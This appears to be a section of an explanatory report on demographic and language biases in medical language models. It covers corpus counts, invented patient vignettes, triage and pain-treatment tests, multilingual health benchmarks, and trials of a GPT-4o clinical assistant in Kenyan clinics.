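Text can also tie a disease to one group. Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, searched the RedPajama corpus for 18 diseases and looked for words about race or sex in the surrounding 100 words. Only 8% of the disease mentions had a racial term nearby. Of those terms, 46% referred to Black people, who are 12% of the US population, and 38% to White people, who are 58%. Some of the matches for "black" probably referred to the colour. Hansen and colleagues also point to a "white default", in which writers assume that a patient is White and mention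 race only when the patient is not.

These distortions matter when a model ranks possible diagnoses. A doctor considers how well each disease fits the symptoms and how common it is among people like the patient. Suppose that of 100 women with the same symptoms, 50 have heart failure and 50 have anxiety, and that heart failure is equally common in men and women. A model that had learned that 90% of heart failure patients are men would in effect count only 10 women with heart failure instead of 50. It would put the chance of heart failure at 10 in 60, or 17%, when the true chance is 50%. (The split between heart failure and anxiety is invented.)

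### Comparing a corpus, its models and reality

Chen and colleagues chose The Pile because developers had trained two families of open models, Pythia and Mamba, on it alone. They counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared within 250 tokens of terms for six racial or ethnic groups and three genders. They then measured the probability each model assigned to sentences stating that patients with a given disease usually belong to a given group, and averaged the results over ten wordings to rank the groups for each disease. They found consistent official figures on real prevalence for only 15 of the diseases.

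To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's τ:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of groups that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated ones score about 0. Five groups make ten pairs, so two rankings that agree on seven pairs and disagree on three score 0.4.

The rankings from Pythia and Mamba had almost no correlation with real prevalence, whatever the size of the model. They were usually closer to the counts in The Pile, especially for gender, but that correlation was also weak. The racial group that a model ranked first for a disease often differed from the one that The Pile mentioned most. Models ranked Hispanic people second to last for almost every disease, while in The Pile Indigenous people were nearly always second to last. The match was no better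 for diseases that The Pile mentioned more often. The paper's introduction overstates these results when it says that model rankings align with the corpus.

The comparison between the corpus and reality is also hard to interpret because the corpus figures are counts of mentions, while the real figures are rates of disease. The United States has nearly five times as many White people as Black people, so a corpus that mentioned every patient once would still rank White people first for most diseases. The table shows the size of this effect for diabetes. Its last column multiplies each group's rate by its share of the population, which gives only a rough estimate because the rates are adjusted for age.

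| Group | Mentions near "diabetes" in The Pile | Share of these mentions | Diabetes per 10,000 people | Rough share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 129,358 | 48% | 860 | 50% |
| Black | 73,293 | 27% | 1,310 | 16% |
| Asian | 28,723 | 11% | 1,140 | 7% |
| Hispanic | 24,370 | 9% | 1,320 | 25% |
| Indigenous | 13,062 | 5% | 2,350 | 2% |

White people's share of mentions is close to their share of patients, even though they rank first by mentions and last by disease rate. Hispanic people are underrepresented, making up about a quarter of the patients but 9% of the mentions, while Black people have a larger share of mentions than of patients. Hansen and colleagues found the same pattern in RedPajama. Both sets of counts include some errors, since Chen and colleagues could not exclude phrases such as "white blood cells".

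They also tested popular open models, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen. None had a correlation with real prevalence above 0.35, and the average was −0.06. For all 15 diseases, Llama 3 70B ranked Asian people first, Hispanic people last and women above men. Asian people actually had the lowest rate for 11 of the 15. A ranking that stays nearly the same for every disease probably reflects how readily the model produces each group's name in such a sentence. The same model might still answer correctly if asked directly how common diabetes is in each group, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

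Further training did little to make the rankings more accurate. For Mistral in English, the correlation between the model's rankings and the real ones was −0.20 before further training and between −0.13 and −0.05 after it, depending on the method. Even a version trained further on biomedical text reached only −0.05.

Chen and colleagues also found that further training usually left the order of the groups almost unchanged, but it could greatly change how often each group came first. The original Mistral model ranked Black people first for 51 of the 89 diseases. After training on example conversations, it ranked White people first for 87. The two sets of rankings still had a correlation of 0.92, because swapping the top two of six groups reverses only one of 15 pairs. Further training can therefore change which group a model ranks first without making its rankings more realistic.

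### The patients that models invent

Teachers use short descriptions of invented patients, called *vignettes*, to train medical students. In 2024, Zack and colleagues had GPT-4 write vignettes for 18 conditions and compared the patients' race and sex with US estimates. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025 that work through a problem before answering. They ran each of ten prompts per condition 100 times on each model, producing 36,000 vignettes.

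| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions where a racial group's share was off by more than 20 points | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions where the balance of the sexes was off by more than 20 points | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Median overrepresentation of Black patients | 15 points | 44 points | 31 points |

The newer models were no better than GPT-4 overall, although Docking and colleagues took GPT-4's figures from the earlier study instead of rerunning it. All three models overrepresented Black patients in conditions such as sarcoidosis, lupus and high blood pressure.

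A model can make these errors even if it has learned the right rates. As with minority opinions, it can leave out the less common sex by always choosing the likelier one. The results for sex fit this explanation, because the newer models consistently exaggerated the share of whichever sex was in the majority. Docking and colleagues also read DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for 20 vignettes, which often referred to a disease being more common in some group but never included actual figures.

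Word counts alone may not explain why GPT-4 associates heart disease with men. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* reports that 90% of the heart failure patients GPT-4 invented were men, compared with about 50% of real ones. Yet in The Pile, only 52% of the mentions of men or women near "cardiovascular disease" are of men, as are 56% of those near heart attacks. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's corpus, so we can't check whether its proportions are similar.

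Hansen and colleagues found other cases where GPT-4's vignettes exaggerated the text's skew or reversed it. Their corpus slightly overrepresented Black people near mentions of high blood pressure, and GPT-4's vignettes overrepresented them massively. Hispanic people were underrepresented in text about tuberculosis but overrepresented in GPT-4's vignettes. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a strong association from a small part of its corpus, or connect a group with a disease through a third idea such as poverty.

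A teacher who used these vignettes would give students a distorted picture of their future patients, and some people might be missing altogether. In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025) asked two older GPT models to generate 250 British patients each, without specifying any illness. None of the patients were very young or older people.

### When should a patient's group change the answer?

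Treating groups differently is sometimes good medicine. High blood pressure affects about 32.2% of Black Americans and 23.9% of White Americans, according to the official figures in *Cross-Care*, so a doctor could reasonably be a little quicker to check for it in a Black patient. But once the patient's blood pressure is in the notes, race adds little to the diagnosis.

From these rates, Black people make up roughly 17% of Americans with high blood pressure (counting only Black, White, Hispanic and Asian people), so a model that nearly always describes such a patient as Black exaggerates a real difference into a stereotype. Hansen and colleagues make the same point about lupus, which is much more common in women but also affects men.

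Income is a clearer case, because two people with the same symptoms and medical history equally need a scan, whatever they earn. Homelessness is harder to judge. A patient with nowhere to recover may need a hospital bed that another patient does not, so a different recommendation could be better care.

Tests that add a description of the patient to an existing case can also change a model's answer by accident. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) added phrases about age, sex and race to medical questions, and notes that this can put a 45-year-old in a case about a newborn. A changed answer there may only reflect the contradiction, so the paper calls its method a stress test rather than a clean test of cause.

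### Emergency cases with different social descriptions

The largest test of this kind is *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, which Omar, Soffer and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, repeating each case with 32 patient backgrounds and the same clinical details. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations on how urgent each case was, which tests and treatment to give, and whether to assess the patient's mental health.

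Models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They were also more likely to recommend advanced scans for high-income patients and no further tests for low-income patients. These patterns appeared in all nine models tested.

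The bias is sometimes towards more care, which can also do harm. An unnecessary procedure carries risks, and a psychiatric referral can distract from a physical illness. But a ratio of six or seven is hard to judge without knowing the baseline rate, because a rise from 1% to 6% affects far fewer people than a rise from 10% to 60%.

UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the differences did not match what doctors would recommend. This makes a medical justification less likely, although doctors' decisions are an imperfect standard if doctors are biased too. Prompting reduced GPT-4o's bias in 67% of cases.

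### Tests of pain treatment that found no difference

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models, some with several settings, on six invented cases of acute pain and 50 written by clinicians. Each case appeared with patients of four races and both sexes. Some versions stated the patient's race and sex, and others gave only a name, in case an explicit label made the model more careful.

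None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main set of models showed a statistically significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. A difference of a full point in the models' pain ratings, on a ten-point scale, was also implausible. The results for opioids, a class of strong painkillers, were less precise, and an initial study of four models could not rule out a difference of about 20 percentage points.

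Responses varied much more with the choice of model than with the patient. For the same White male patient, one model and setting gave the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses, while another gave it in 93%, although differences in software and prompt format may explain some of this gap.

Results also depend on the task and the model. An earlier test on the clinician-written cases found differences by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which came before modern post-training. A separate test on 40 real cases found no effect of race or sex on pain treatment in GPT-4 and Gemini. Young and Matthews also cite a study of emergency triage (deciding which patients to see first) in which homelessness, drug use and psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. Post-training may have suppressed some well-known racial biases without removing others.

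Random variation in a model's answers can also look like bias. In one study that Young and Matthews cite, a medical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of cases when researchers reran the same prompt. If a model changes 9% of its answers when a patient's race changes, the changes may be no more than its usual inconsistency.

Their own result has limits. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026. Each model had to answer in a fixed format, and bias might be more likely to appear in a longer conversation. A null result on pain is also weak evidence about who gets a scan.

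### What the 24-study review found

The most widely quoted figure on this subject is that 22 of 24 studies found demographic bias. It comes from *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of peer-reviewed work published from 2018 to July 2024. Gender bias appeared in 15 of 16 studies and racial or ethnic bias in 10 of 11. One of the reviewed studies, Zack and colleagues' test of GPT-4, also found that the model recommended advanced scans less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups.

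The review's table does not match these totals. It lists four studies with minimal, undetectable or statistically insignificant bias, so at most 20 of the 24 studies found bias. Two of those four were about race or ethnicity, so at most 9 of the 11 studies on that subject found it.

Many of the studies were also only loosely related to medical care, covering recommendation letters, advice to students, legal text and the adjectives that Spanish models use for women. Seven used variants of BERT, an older kind of model that mostly classifies text. The studies measured bias too differently for Omar and colleagues to calculate its average size.

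Counting studies in this way also favours a positive result. A study that makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of at least one even if there are no real differences. Omar and colleagues warn that journals publish fewer studies with negative results, and they found that seven of the 24 studies did not clearly account for other factors that could explain a difference. The review shows that many researchers found bias in early models, but it does not measure how often a patient would encounter it now.

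*Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) still cites the figure as evidence about health chatbots. It also reports that, according to OpenAI, over 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week.

### Google's toolbox for finding harm

Changing a label in a case cannot reveal every kind of bias. An answer could be identical for every patient and still blame a community's high death rate from cancer on its members' choices. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, developed a method at Google for finding such problems in long answers. It asks people to look for six things:

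- information that is inaccurate for some groups
- advice that leaves out some groups' experiences
- stereotypes
- failure to mention causes outside a person's control, such as poor access to care
- failure to correct a prejudiced question
- withholding information or opportunities from some groups

Raters can judge a single answer, compare two answers to the same question, or compare answers to two questions that differ only in the patient's identity or circumstances. The toolbox also includes 4,619 questions designed to provoke biased answers. Some are about tropical diseases, and others are based on earlier failures of Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model.

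Pfohl and colleagues collected 17,099 ratings, mostly of answers from Med-PaLM 2. Experts in health equity found bias in 12.6% of its answers to questions the researchers chose because they were likely to cause bias, and in 3.0% of its answers to ordinary health questions. The higher figure is therefore not an estimate of how often users would see bias.

On some questions, the raters' background affected how often they found bias. In a set that mixed ordinary and provocative questions, physicians found bias in 7.8% of answers and equity experts in 22.0%. A company that asked only physicians could miss problems that other people would notice. When raters compared the model's answers with physicians' answers, both groups saw no difference in bias in most cases. When they did see one, they more often judged the model's answer to be less biased.

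### Would a balanced web remove the bias?

If human experts are also biased, giving every group its share of the web would not be enough. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients in which men and women reported similar pain, but 56% of the men and 45% of the women received an opioid. Suppose a corpus described equal numbers of these men and women and recorded their treatment correctly. A model that learned perfectly from this text would still recommend opioids less often for women. (This does not mean that 56% is the right rate, since doctors can also prescribe too many opioids.)

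Doctors' false beliefs can enter text in the same way. Young and Matthews also cite an experiment in which half of the White medical students and residents sampled held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people. Those who held these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower.

Teaching cases distort the picture further, because authors who want students to recognize a disease have a reason to choose typical patients. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* notes that expert-written cases, often adapted from teaching materials and medical literature, may not reflect the diversity of real patients.

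Accurate descriptions of an unequal health system can also lead to dangerous advice. In *Centering health equity in large language model deployment*, Singh, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) describe a test in which ChatGPT recommended the emergency department for insured patients with high-risk chest pain, but either the emergency department or a community health center for uninsured ones. Uninsured Americans often look for cheaper care, and a model could learn this from text they wrote themselves. Singh and colleagues add that hidden instructions from the company selling a medical product can also affect how fairly the product treats patients, whatever the training text contains.

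In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) compared medical literature and web text more directly. They trained nine small models, using three designs and three corpora of 89 billion tokens each. One corpus was mainly scientific papers on health, and the other two, FineWeb and SlimPajama, were general. They then gave the models cases involving pain, with and without the patient's ethnicity, sex or age, and measured the probability each model assigned to each drug. Each group's score was the number of drugs that became significantly more likely when the case mentioned the group, minus the number that became significantly less likely.

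All nine models prescribed differently depending on the patient's group, and replacing web text with medical literature changed this bias but didn't remove it. Models trained on medical literature tended to prescribe more pain relief when the case described the patient as Black or Asian, while those trained on general text tended to prescribe less. For elderly patients, the medical models prescribed fewer opioids and the general models prescribed more pain relief.

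The general models also tended to prescribe fewer opioids when the case described the patient as White, so part of the effect may come from mentioning ethnicity at all. The models had fewer than 200 million parameters, far too few for practical medical use. The score counts affected drugs but doesn't measure how large each change was. None of the three corpora was demographically balanced, so the experiment doesn't show how training on balanced web text would change the results.

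Missing text is a weak explanation for many of the biases in this section. Women and Black Americans appear often in writing about disease, even if other people wrote much of it, and the problem seems to be how they are described there. Missing text is a more plausible explanation for Hispanic Americans, who are mentioned near diabetes far less often than their share of patients would suggest. Even for them, the tuberculosis vignettes show that a model can overrepresent a group that rarely appears in its training text.

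## How well do health chatbots serve people whose language or country is thin online?

A health chatbot can misunderstand a question, or understand it and still give a worse answer than it would in English. It can also give an answer that is right in another country but wrong where the person lives, because diseases, available drugs, official guidelines or costs differ.

Suppose a mother in a district with malaria asks a chatbot about her child's fever in her own language. The chatbot might misread her word for fever as hot weather. It might interpret the word correctly but leave out a danger sign that it would have listed in English. Or it might recommend fluids, paracetamol and rest, which would be complete and accurate advice for a family in London, and never suggest a malaria test. Researchers who translate an American medical exam into her language could detect the missing danger sign,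 but probably not the other two errors.

### "Thrown away water"

The Associated Press article *Gates Foundation aims to make AI accessible to more languages* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of the first failure, taken from a Gates Foundation report. A pregnant woman in Malawi says that her "water has broken", and a model translates her words literally into English as "thrown away water".

When a woman's waters break, the sac of fluid around the baby has torn. Labour usually follows, and the risk of infection rises if it doesn't, so she should contact a midwife or clinic promptly, and urgently if the baby is not yet due. A chatbot that receives only the English sentence has nothing to prompt this advice, and might ask whether she has enough clean water at home. This could happen even if its medical knowledge were perfect, and a doctor who checked the English transcript would see a sensible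 reply to an odd message.

More text in the woman's language would prevent this error only if some of it used the phrase in this sense. Midwives hear such phrases every day but, like the nurse in an earlier section who posts in French, may never write them on a public website. If told that the woman is 38 weeks pregnant, a model might also interpret the phrase correctly or respond with a question about whether fluid is leaking. Her answer would make the meaning clear in any language.

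### The language gap in 2023

In *Better to Ask in English*, Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. They took 2,070 health questions with answers from trusted medical sources, translated the questions from English into Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, and compared the model's answers with the trusted ones. The table combines their three sets of questions.

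| Language | More complete and appropriate than the trusted answer | Contradicted the trusted answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 0.5% |
| Spanish | 80% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 77% | 3.2% |
| Hindi | 54% | 5.4% |

Contradictions were about ten times as likely in Hindi as in English, although they were uncommon in both. Most of the other weaker answers in Hindi were less complete, and missing information is harder for a patient to notice than a language error.

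GPT-3.5 also graded the answers, so part of the gap could come from worse grading in Hindi. Medical experts checked 103 gradings in each language and agreed with 94% of those in English and 84% of those in Hindi. However, Jin and colleagues could recruit only one expert for Hindi.

They also measured *consistency*, by asking each question ten times and comparing the answers, and *verifiability*, which is how well the model could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On the worst consistency measure, Hindi scored 50.5% lower than English, Chinese 28.3% lower and Spanish 9.1% lower. Verifiability was about the same in Spanish as in English, but lower by up to 14.6% in Chinese and 23.4% in Hindi. A Hindi speaker who asked the chatbot to double-check its own advice would therefore have got less reliable help than an English speaker.

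All four languages have hundreds of millions of speakers and a lot of text online, so the study could not show how well the model serves speakers of smaller languages.

### Has the gap narrowed?

It probably has for widely spoken languages. Han, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting health equity through linguistic justice*, gave four models 442 questions from Chinese and American medical licensing exams, translated into four other languages. The table shows how far the models' average accuracy in each translation fell below their accuracy on the Chinese and English versions. It also gives each language's share of ROOTS, an open multilingual corpus, as a rough guide to how much text is available.

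| Language | Text in ROOTS, compared with English | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| Arabic | 15.4% | 10.3% |
| Hindi | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Bengali | 3.8% | 7.2% |

The two studies cannot show how much of the gap has closed. The 4.6% fall in Hindi looks much better than the 2023 results, but picking an answer from a list is easier than writing one. One of the four models was also GPT-3.5, which may have made the average worse than newer models alone would.

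The amount of text does not explain this table well. Portuguese and Arabic make up almost the same share of ROOTS, yet accuracy barely fell in Portuguese and fell most in Arabic. Han and colleagues attribute the Portuguese result to the language's similarity to Spanish and French, which lets a model apply what it has learned from them. Rolf and colleagues' formula allows for this benefit. Translation is another possible cause. GPT-4o translated the questions, and if it made more mistakes in Arabic, those mistakes would have lowered the models' scores.

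The largest recent comparison includes four African languages with far less text online. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models on 9,670 medical items in 12 languages, running every test five times. Nearly all the models did significantly worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu than in the questions' original language. Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu were difficult for every model.

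The best average scores across the 12 languages were 77.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 77.2% for o4-mini and 76.0% for GPT-5. An average like this can hide a large gap. If a model scored 85% in each of the eight bigger languages, an overall average of 77% would mean about 61% in the four African ones. (The 85% is invented.)

These scores also depend on translation, this time by Claude models. For the eight bigger languages, the translation system could look up terms in a medical dictionary of about 350,000 entries, but it had no such dictionary for the African languages, so some of the gap for those languages may come from badly translated questions. But translation is unlikely to explain the whole advantage of English. When the original questions were in Spanish, the versions in every other language were also translations, yet the gaps between the bigger languages were much smaller than when the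 originals were in English.

Yang and colleagues also tried 30 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of open-ended health conversations, in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Swahili and Yoruba. They still found differences between languages, although 30 questions are too few to detect small differences.

Extra medical training did not reliably help. Google's MedGemma models did better than the general models they were based on, but several other medical models did worse than theirs. Training models to reason before answering helped more often. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 74.6%, compared with 69.2% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to the minimum, so its score probably understates its ability. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which may well do better. The studies suggest that the gap has become small for speakers of some large languages,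 but that speakers of Wolof or Zulu still got clearly worse answers as of 2025.

### English that differs from the usual kind

Chatbots can misunderstand people even when they write in English. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed the style of 61 messages from invented cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit, without changing the medical facts. They added typos, extra spaces, exclamation marks, or uncertain or colourful language, used all lower or upper case, or swapped or removed the patient's gender. Four models then advised whether each patient should manage at home, see a clinician or have something such as a lab test.

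A model can give different answers to the same message by chance, so the researchers first measured how often this happened. The table shows the increase above that level, in percentage points, for the advice about managing at home.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Patient wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
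| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Advice to manage at home rose by about 5 percentage points on average, and such advice to patients who needed more care rose by about 4. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* overstates the rise as 7 to 9 percent, a figure that counts changes of advice in either direction. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the shift towards too little care. Women were also more often wrongly advised not to see a clinician.

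In a second test, the models had to diagnose 1,333 cases, some of them in simulated conversations. Accuracy fell by about 7 points whether the researchers added spaces, introduced typos or changed the patient's gender. Most of the cases came from public exam questions, so the models may have memorized some of them during training, and any alteration could make a memorized answer harder to recall.

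The study is strong evidence that style can affect a model's advice, but weaker evidence about particular groups of people. It used typos and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English or little experience with computers. Someone who learned English as an adult is more likely to choose an unexpected word or translate an idiom literally, as in the Malawi example, than to type double spaces. The study also used a small model, Llama 3 8B, both to write the uncertain and colourful versions and to classify the advice. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now old.

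It is also unclear whether missing text caused these errors. Web text contains many typos and lower-case messages, though filters may remove some of them, while medical exams and journals contain very few. A model might therefore have learned to read such messages but rarely seen one followed by careful medical advice. According to MIT News, the same changes did not affect human clinicians' accuracy in the researchers' follow-up work.

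### Right in one country, wrong in another

Even when a model interprets a question correctly, its answer may not suit the person's country. Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) built *AfriMed-QA*, a test of African medicine, to look for this problem. Their 621 contributors, from more than 60 medical schools in 16 countries, wrote 15,275 questions and answers in English. About 4,000 are multiple-choice exam questions, and 10,000 are questions a member of the public might ask. Contributors had to use African sources and avoid material for the US medical licensing exam.

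Of the 30 models tested, GPT-4o scored highest on the experts' multiple-choice questions, at 79%. This was 8.9 percentage points below its score on questions from the US exam. The gap was 5.6 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.5 for Gemma 2B, a much smaller model.

Olatunji and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from training data that is mostly Western, and they give good reasons why medicine varies by place. A rash looks different on dark skin, cancer patients in many African countries first see a doctor at a later stage, and treatment depends on which drugs and equipment a hospital has. But the African exam questions may also be harder, and models are more likely to have seen the American ones in training. Trainees wrote most of the questions that mentioned an African place, which may be why the models did better on those than on the experts' questions.

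The results for individual countries are also hard to interpret. Models scored differently on questions from South Africa and Nigeria, but many of the South African questions were about children's medicine, while many of the Nigerian ones were about pathology or pregnancy and childbirth. More than 60% of the experts' questions came from West Africa, so the results are weaker evidence about the rest of the continent.

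Scores on the test have risen quickly. GPT-3.5 scored 56%, GPT-4 76% and GPT-4o 79%, all on questions written too recently to be in their training data. But most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters scored between 40% and 60%. A clinic with a poor internet connection may need a small model that runs on its own computer, so it could miss much of this progress.

A multiple-choice exam also cannot detect some local errors, such as a chatbot recommending a drug that is medically correct but costs a family a month's income or isn't sold at any nearby pharmacy. *Can artificial intelligence revolutionize healthcare in the Global South?* (2025), a review of 24 studies, concludes that health applications trained on data from rich countries need recalibrating before they will work well in poorer ones.

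Training on more languages would not solve this problem by itself, because a user's language doesn't reliably show where they are. A question about a fever in Portuguese could come from Lisbon or rural Mozambique, and the right advice may differ between the two. Han and colleagues argue that a model should follow the clinical guidelines of the user's country, which requires knowing where the user is.

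### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence of benefit comes from Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship, see most of its patients. They use a tool called AI Consult, which sends their notes to GPT-4o during the visit and displays a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal means the model has found a possible serious error. The clinician has to acknowledge the signal before continuing, but makes all the decisions.

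In Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer named Njeri describes hearing a whoosh through the stethoscope while examining an infant. Njeri credits AI Consult with prompting a referral that led to a diagnosis of a heart defect, and says the child "would have just gone home" otherwise.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the tool helps more generally. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics from late January to mid-April 2025. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits and 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table covers the period after the first month. Its error rates are approximate, calculated from the reductions the study reports.

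| Type of error | Visits without AI Consult | Visits with AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. The doctors still found treatment errors in about half of the visits where clinicians had the tool.

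In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4% with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then coached its clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, but stayed at about 40% among clinicians who could not see the alerts. A clinic that installed the same software without this coaching and feedback might gain much less.

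Some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, because clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes and the doctors who rated the visits judged only what the notes contained. Two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether there was an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and helped analyse it. Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those seen by clinicians with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Only about four in ten patients answered the follow-up call.

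*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of almost the same tool, with patients' health as the main outcome. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a mistake.

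After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with a plausible range from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, that range is from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. The trial rules out a large effect on short-term failure but not a modest benefit. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, so even a useful tool can prevent only a few failures.

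The trial did confirm that notes improved. Experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% fully or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 20% of the alerts. The model cost about four US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient.

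Penda's tool avoids some of the problems described above. The clinician talks to the patient and writes the notes, so the model does not have to interpret a phrase like "thrown away water". Penda also gave the model summaries of Kenyan guidelines and information on local diseases, and adjusted it to stop suggesting tests that the clinics could not do. Clinicians still asked for more locally available drugs and closer alignment with Kenyan guidelines, naming meningitis, heart attacks and very high blood pressure as problem areas. These results therefore can't show how well a chatbot would serve a patient at home who describes symptoms in Swahili.

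### Compared with what other care?

GPT-4o did worse on African exam questions than on American ones, yet it seems to have reduced errors in Nairobi. Both findings can be true because a tool only has to improve on the care people already get. Agweyu and colleagues note that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Seeing a health worker is not always enough either, since 60% of deaths in low- and middle-income countries from conditions that good care could treat are among people who had already seen one.

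A tool can therefore help people whose language or country has little text online and still widen the gap between them and everyone else. The invented figures below show how often two groups get correct advice.

| | Without a chatbot | With a chatbot | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers in a rich city | 80% | 92% | 12 points |
| Wolof speakers in a rural district | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

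Both groups are better off with the chatbot, but the difference between them grows from 30 to 32 points. Withdrawing it would narrow the gap but leave both groups with worse advice. If the Wolof version were as good as the English one, the rural group would probably gain more, because it starts with more errors to correct.

The benefit also depends on what the chatbot replaces. The same Wolof speaker gains if she would otherwise guess or ask a drug seller who is right half the time, but loses if the chatbot's answer leads her to skip a visit to a nurse who is right 75% of the time. Penda's tool carried little of this risk because everyone in the studies saw a clinician.

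User satisfaction is a poor guide to which of these is happening. In blind ratings for AfriMed-QA, members of the public strongly preferred models' answers to clinicians' shorter ones, but nobody asked them to judge whether the answers were correct. At Penda, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines went elsewhere for more care, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they got the medicine they wanted, not whether they needed it.

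## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

A developer who wants a model to serve Wolof speakers better can collect more Wolof text, repeat existing text in training, or translate text from another language. The developer can also leave the corpus unchanged and give the model local information when someone asks a question. Researchers have tested all of these approaches, but mostly on general language tasks, so the benefit to patients often has to be inferred.

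### Collecting what the crawler misses

Common Crawl's Web Languages project asks volunteers to list websites in their own languages, then adds the addresses to the list its crawler starts from. In about a year, 67 people added over 4,700 addresses through 266 contributions, according to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025). Lists for 42 languages, including widely spoken ones such as Russian and Japanese, still needed a native speaker to check them.

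This is a tiny number of addresses for an archive of billions of pages, but it could matter for a language with few pages in the archive. A recent crawl would have about 100,000 pages in Amharic. If volunteers found ten new Amharic sites and the crawler saved 1,000 pages from each, the total would rise by a tenth.

Checking sites takes a lot of work. Ten annotators spent about four months rating 30,000 domains from the Arabic-speaking world before researchers in Qatar gave the list to Common Crawl. Burchell, the engineer who processed the list, removed sites that were low-quality, offensive, unreachable or no longer in Arabic, which left 18,200. Fewer than half of the sites that passed the quality checks had appeared in the three most recent crawls, so the list could recover a lot of Arabic text. But the researchers had compiled it from older Common Crawl archives, so it can't include sites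 the crawler never found. Burchell expects the archive's Arabic content to grow but has not reported a measurement.

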